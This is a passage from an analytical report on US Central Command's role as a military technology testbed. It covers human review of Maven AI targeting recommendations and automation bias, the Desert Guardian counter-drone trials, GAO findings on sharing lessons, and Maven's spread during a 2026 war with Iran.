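Moore's answer was to have people check the tools' output, and there is some evidence that this works. After October 7, staff rejected tools that weren't ready, so they were not accepting whatever engineers gave them. But it is easier to reject a clumsy tool than to spot one bad recommendation from a tool that usually works. Airwars reports that the accuracy of Maven's vision models can fall below 30 percent in desert like that of western Iraq, though it doesn't say how it defines accuracy. If the models are wrong that often,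 Moore is probably right that people notice. A better model may be harder to supervise, because someone who has agreed with it 99 times in a row is likely to check its next recommendation less carefully.

Speed makes this harder. Airwars also reports that Maven can make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If a cell of 20 people split the checking equally and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. Airwars quotes an Israeli intelligence source who, working with a different system in Gaza, spent about 20 seconds on each target and felt like nothing more than "a stamp of approval". CENTCOM's staff were probably less rushed in February 2024, when they had five days to prepare their response. The 2026 war with Iran was much faster. Former officials cited in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) thought the systems had largely worked as programmed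 but that the humans might be unable to keep up.

The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, repeated Moore's assurance during that war, saying that humans make the final decisions on targets. Klare quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes.

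A careful check can also fail because the checker relies on the same bad information as the software. On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them children. Klare says it is unclear whether AI played a role, and officials told The New York Times that human error was more likely the cause. According to CENTCOM's preliminary assessment, American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. An officer checking a proposed target against those maps would have found that they matched.

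Neither Cooper's assurance nor Amaral's warning includes a measurement of how many mistakes people catch. CENTCOM was unusually well placed to measure this. In any round of Digital Falcon Oasis, engineers could have planted false targets among the real ones, counted how many the staff approved, and tried again with twice as many targets and half as much time. Each false target the staff approved would have been the kind of low-stakes failure Moore wanted. CENTCOM does not appear to have published a trial like this.

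## Central Command as a testbed for the rest of the military

Moore offered to have CENTCOM test technology from the rest of the Pentagon as well as its own. At the Intel conference in November 2023, she said the command was volunteering to be "the integration testbed for the department". An integration testbed is a place where people try to get new tools working with the systems and data a headquarters already has, so that others can use the results. According to DefenseScoop, Moore invited the rest of the Pentagon to send its unfinished products to CENTCOM, which would supply realistic data, users and surroundings.

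At the CSIS event in September 2024, Moore also described this as market research for the services. Before a service committed to a product for the long term, CENTCOM could tell it whether the product worked as promised and which terms the contract needed so that the product would keep working with everything else.

CENTCOM's offer to serve as a testbed helps a unit in Germany or Japan only if CENTCOM finds faults that ordinary tests miss, the same faults matter elsewhere, and a military service then acts on them. Moore and her colleagues had good examples of CENTCOM finding faults, but much less evidence that those faults mattered elsewhere or that a service acted on them.

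### What the Middle East can teach other regions

Sand is the simplest example, which Miller, the Army's CTO, raised at the CSIS event. It gets into moving parts, and cameras work badly when light bounces off sand and moisture. Miller said nobody talked about this in laboratories or while choosing what to buy. Allen, the moderator, added that helicopter engines are hot enough to melt sand, which leaves glass inside them when they cool. An engineer can blow sand at a camera in a laboratory, but it is much harder to reproduce the sand together with a tired crew and an enemy who changes tactics.

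But Miller also said that in the Pacific, condensation forms when people switch off a roomful of computers, and the Army had not planned for that either. A trial at a dry desert base would not have revealed the problem. Together, his two examples better support testing equipment in every region than sending it all to CENTCOM.

The same objection applies to software. American troops in the Middle East have worked for years from large, established bases, where a company can station an engineer to help. Miller called this a hangover from the war on terror. He said the Army could not afford an engineer for every use, and could not expect to have one in a large war in Europe or the Pacific. Digital Falcon Oasis depended on engineers who were close at hand and on good connections between Florida and the Gulf. Russia or China would presumably try to cut those connections early in a war, so a tool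 that officers in Qatar love may be useless to a company commander in a forest. (Desert Sentry, which kept the engineers away from the users, was a more relevant test for this.)

Moore said that the process for finding a solution would "somewhat rhyme" from one command to another, though she did not claim that every command needed the same tools. In 2026 Lieutenant Colonel Jared Bindl, US Africa Command's first chief innovation officer, similarly said that the commands share many problems, with regional differences, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. Africa Command wants tech innovation to offset troops’ shrinking ground presence*.

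This is a more plausible claim than saying that CENTCOM's results hold everywhere, but a smaller one. If every command still has to do its own testing, CENTCOM is only a good example to copy.

### Desert Guardian

For Desert Guardian, a series of counter-drone trials, Moore picked a problem that is nearly the same everywhere. According to C4ISRNET (2024), CENTCOM's innovation team began visiting bases in the Middle East in March 2024 to watch operators track drones. The operators had many sensors, but the sensors did not always share data, so people had to compare several displays to make sure everyone had seen the same threat.

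At the CSIS event, Moore described base defense centers with a different screen every couple of feet. When a drone was a few minutes away, people ran between the screens or shouted what they saw to one another. Users told her team that each excellent new sensor made their job harder because it came with another screen.

CENTCOM tested whether each sensor could detect drones, but Moore said the main measure was whether it could "pass data to a screen that is not yours". The sensor's maker had to explain its message format and show that the data arrived. The screen's supplier had to document its application programming interface (API), the rules other programs follow to connect to it.

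CENTCOM held the first exercise from September 30 to October 4, 2024, at Fort Drum in upstate New York. The site was far from any desert, but the users were realistic because they came from the 10th Mountain Division, which often deploys to the Middle East. One of them said the shared display was "way simpler than our previous systems", according to Bowers (2024), in *10th Mountain Division hosts Desert Guardian*. The display was Lattice, a product of the defense company Anduril. Anduril reported that more than ten sensor teams connected equipment to it, including a Lockheed Martin radar, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Sensor integration efforts demonstrated at CENTCOM C-UAS exercise*.

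A test in New York can show whether a radar can send a message to another company's screen, and the result should hold in Poland or Guam, but it is poor evidence that the combined picture would help during an attack on a base in Iraq, with airliners and stray balloons also overhead. CENTCOM planned a second exercise at a Middle Eastern base for early 2025, and Microwave Journal reported that Lockheed Martin was preparing for it. CENTCOM does not appear to have announced any results. Anduril's count also leaves out how many drones the sensors missed.

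Moore wanted to give other buyers a playbook of reusable contract wording and questions for suppliers, so that a command could choose different sensors and still make them share data. The Army worked with CENTCOM on the trials, and the two compared contracts. Miller said a company that refused to share its documentation could leave, and he wanted contracts that the Army could exit more easily.

Allen said that when he heard of one command's lessons quickly reaching all the others, "my immediate assumption is it's a hoax". Miller replied that he knew the Army office that buys air-defense systems was going to use the lessons from Desert Guardian. Miller may well have been right, but he was speaking 17 days before the first exercise began. An Army contract containing the playbook's wording would be much better evidence.

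Two years later, Lattice was the new feature of Falcon Peak, Northern Command's own series of counter-drone exercises (Vincent, 2026, *What’s unique about Northcom’s Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise*). Desert Guardian may have helped Lattice get there, or Anduril may just be good at selling it. If most commands end up with the same display, they will have trouble replacing Anduril, even though they could easily replace a sensor.

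### Getting the lessons to other units

The most direct way to pass lessons to the services was to include them in the exercises. Moore made this point with a comparison to a race car, whose builders have to know about one another's parts. Fanelli, the Navy's acting CTO, gave the best testimony that this worked. He said at the CSIS event that during these exercises the Navy might find that it had a better data feed nine months from delivery, and ask whether it could deliver some of it sooner. The Navy also found out when nobody was using a product it was still buying or maintaining. Moore told DefenseScoop that the Marine Corps asked to try exchanging data with CENTCOM's tools in the October 2024 round.

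This is a sensible way to spread lessons because the services control the money. But Fanelli did not name any product that the Navy had canceled as a result, and he and Miller were praising a partner sitting next to them.

CENTCOM also took part in the Global Information Dominance Experiments (GIDE), which the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office runs about every three months. Each event uses live data to work on a particular mission or region. Moore expected the office to pass CENTCOM's lessons to the other commands through these events.

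The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined how well this was going. Its auditors worked from December 2022 to April 2025, a period that covers most of Moore's tenure, and met officials from all 11 combatant commands. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) includes one good example of a lesson that spread. CENTCOM planners used to collect information from operations and logistics staff separately, then combine it in slides to see whether the supplies could support a plan. The Chief Digital and AI Office connected two systems so that planners could see supply problems immediately, and some other commands adopted the tool.

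GAO found this was not typical. The organizations running GIDE and similar experiments had often collected lessons but had not shared them widely, and some important participants knew little about the experiments and their successes. Officials at the 18th Airborne Corps, whose Scarlet Dragon exercises were the model for CENTCOM's, said other units struggled to repeat the corps's results because nobody had written formal guidelines. GAO warned that units might spend time on problems others had already solved.

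The finding is a serious problem for the testbed idea, although it covers the whole department and does not show that CENTCOM was worse at sharing than anyone else. Moore's method depends on conversation between people working on the same tool, which does little for units that were not involved. GAO recommended that the secretary of defense set up a way to collect and share lessons. The Pentagon agreed, but GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

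Experiments in the Middle East could not remove some obstacles. According to GAO, the United States may have separate data-sharing agreements with Australia and Japan, but it cannot put both on one network unless they also agree to share with each other. *At last, Army seeing progress in Pacific network* (Williams, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Army and its Pacific partners were getting closer to a system that would put their data on a single screen, but did not yet have one.

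### The spread of the Maven Smart System

The targeting software spread much more successfully than the lessons did. Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record by the end of the 2026 fiscal year, and the Pentagon requested $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network. According to Harper, as the number of users doubled in 2026, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, said that "everybody wants this" and that Maven was going to every command and to the National Guard Bureau.

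The war with Iran helps explain the growth. CSIS says the first day's total of more than 1,000 targets was ten times what had been possible before Maven. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

These numbers leave little doubt that the software works at a large scale. They are weaker evidence of whether CENTCOM's results hold elsewhere, because Iran is in CENTCOM's own region and the command was using a tool it had adapted to its own staff, data and bases.

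Maven's growth fits Moore's theory that demand from operators will get a good tool across the "valley of death". But it is an easy case, because the Pentagon had been paying for Project Maven since 2017 and Palantir was large enough to survive the wait. A stronger test would be an unknown product that CENTCOM's users liked and a military service then funded.

Most of the credit for Maven belongs to Palantir, the 18th Airborne Corps, Kurilla, and Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director five years before Moore joined CENTCOM. Even the 90-day timetable came partly from GIDE, which Moore said at the CSIS event had provided "a drumbeat for our exercises".

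It is hard to divide the credit more exactly because several programs can be credited with the same improvement. CENTCOM told GAO that capabilities from a GIDE event let it identify and act on ten times as many targets in a day. That closely resembles the tenfold gain that CSIS attributes to Maven.

Kurilla would probably have brought Maven to CENTCOM without Moore. Her office contributed more to spreading it through the headquarters and getting the services to connect their systems. Desert Guardian and Desert Sentry are more clearly her and her colleagues' work, but their effect outside CENTCOM is much harder to see.

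### After Moore

Moore expected Digital Falcon Oasis to continue without her once the October 2024 round had put it on CENTCOM's formal schedule. "Even if I were to get kidnapped tomorrow, the exercise series would continue," she told DefenseScoop. She left the job soon afterward, and CENTCOM does not appear to have publicized another round under that name. The command may have ended the series, renamed it or stopped publicizing it. Staff were already using the software every day, so the exercises could also have become part of their ordinary work.

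Moore's office was still operating in February 2025, when one of its officers toured units in the region for a third round of Innovation Oasis, the ideas competition that Sergeant Reeve won in 2022, according to AFCENT's *379th AEW hosts Innovation Oasis III Roadshow* (2025). DefenseScoop's *Central Command gets new chief technology officer* (2025) still called the command a test bed that month, and Shanaberger, Moore's successor, called it a "proving ground" in CENTCOM's announcement of her appointment.

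The work continued under a new commander, Admiral Cooper. In September 2025, American and Saudi forces held what CENTCOM's *U.S., Saudis Lead Largest Counter-Drone Exercise in Middle East* (2025) calls the region's biggest live-fire counter-drone exercise. A week later, CENTCOM (2025) announced the Rapid Employment Joint Task Force, led by the CTO. Shanaberger said its goal was to give troops combat-ready equipment "in 60 days or less" (Maher, 2025, *CENTCOM launching joint task force to accelerate delivery of novel tech*). In July 2026, the command announced a roughly 20-person AI task force with the United Arab Emirates (Stassis, 2026, *US Central Command, UAE to launch artifical intelligence task force*).

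Moore's 90-day cycle ended with users trying the tool again. The task force's 60-day goal is shorter, but the task force meets it when the equipment arrives, even if users then dislike it.

Other commands have started to work similarly. When the Iran war began, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo around the world, put data scientists on its operations floor for the first time. They had 24 hours to build a basic version of each tool, then improved it using operators' comments. According to *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026), they made about 33 apps in the first two weeks, all connected to Maven. One summarized the past day's movements for the commander in about 15 seconds, a job that used to occupy four or five people for hours.

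This is very close to what Moore had recommended, and much faster than every 90 days. But Ryan Samuelson, the command's chief data and AI officer, did not credit her or CENTCOM when he described it. His command was also an early user of Maven, and the idea of putting engineers next to users could have come from any commercial software team.
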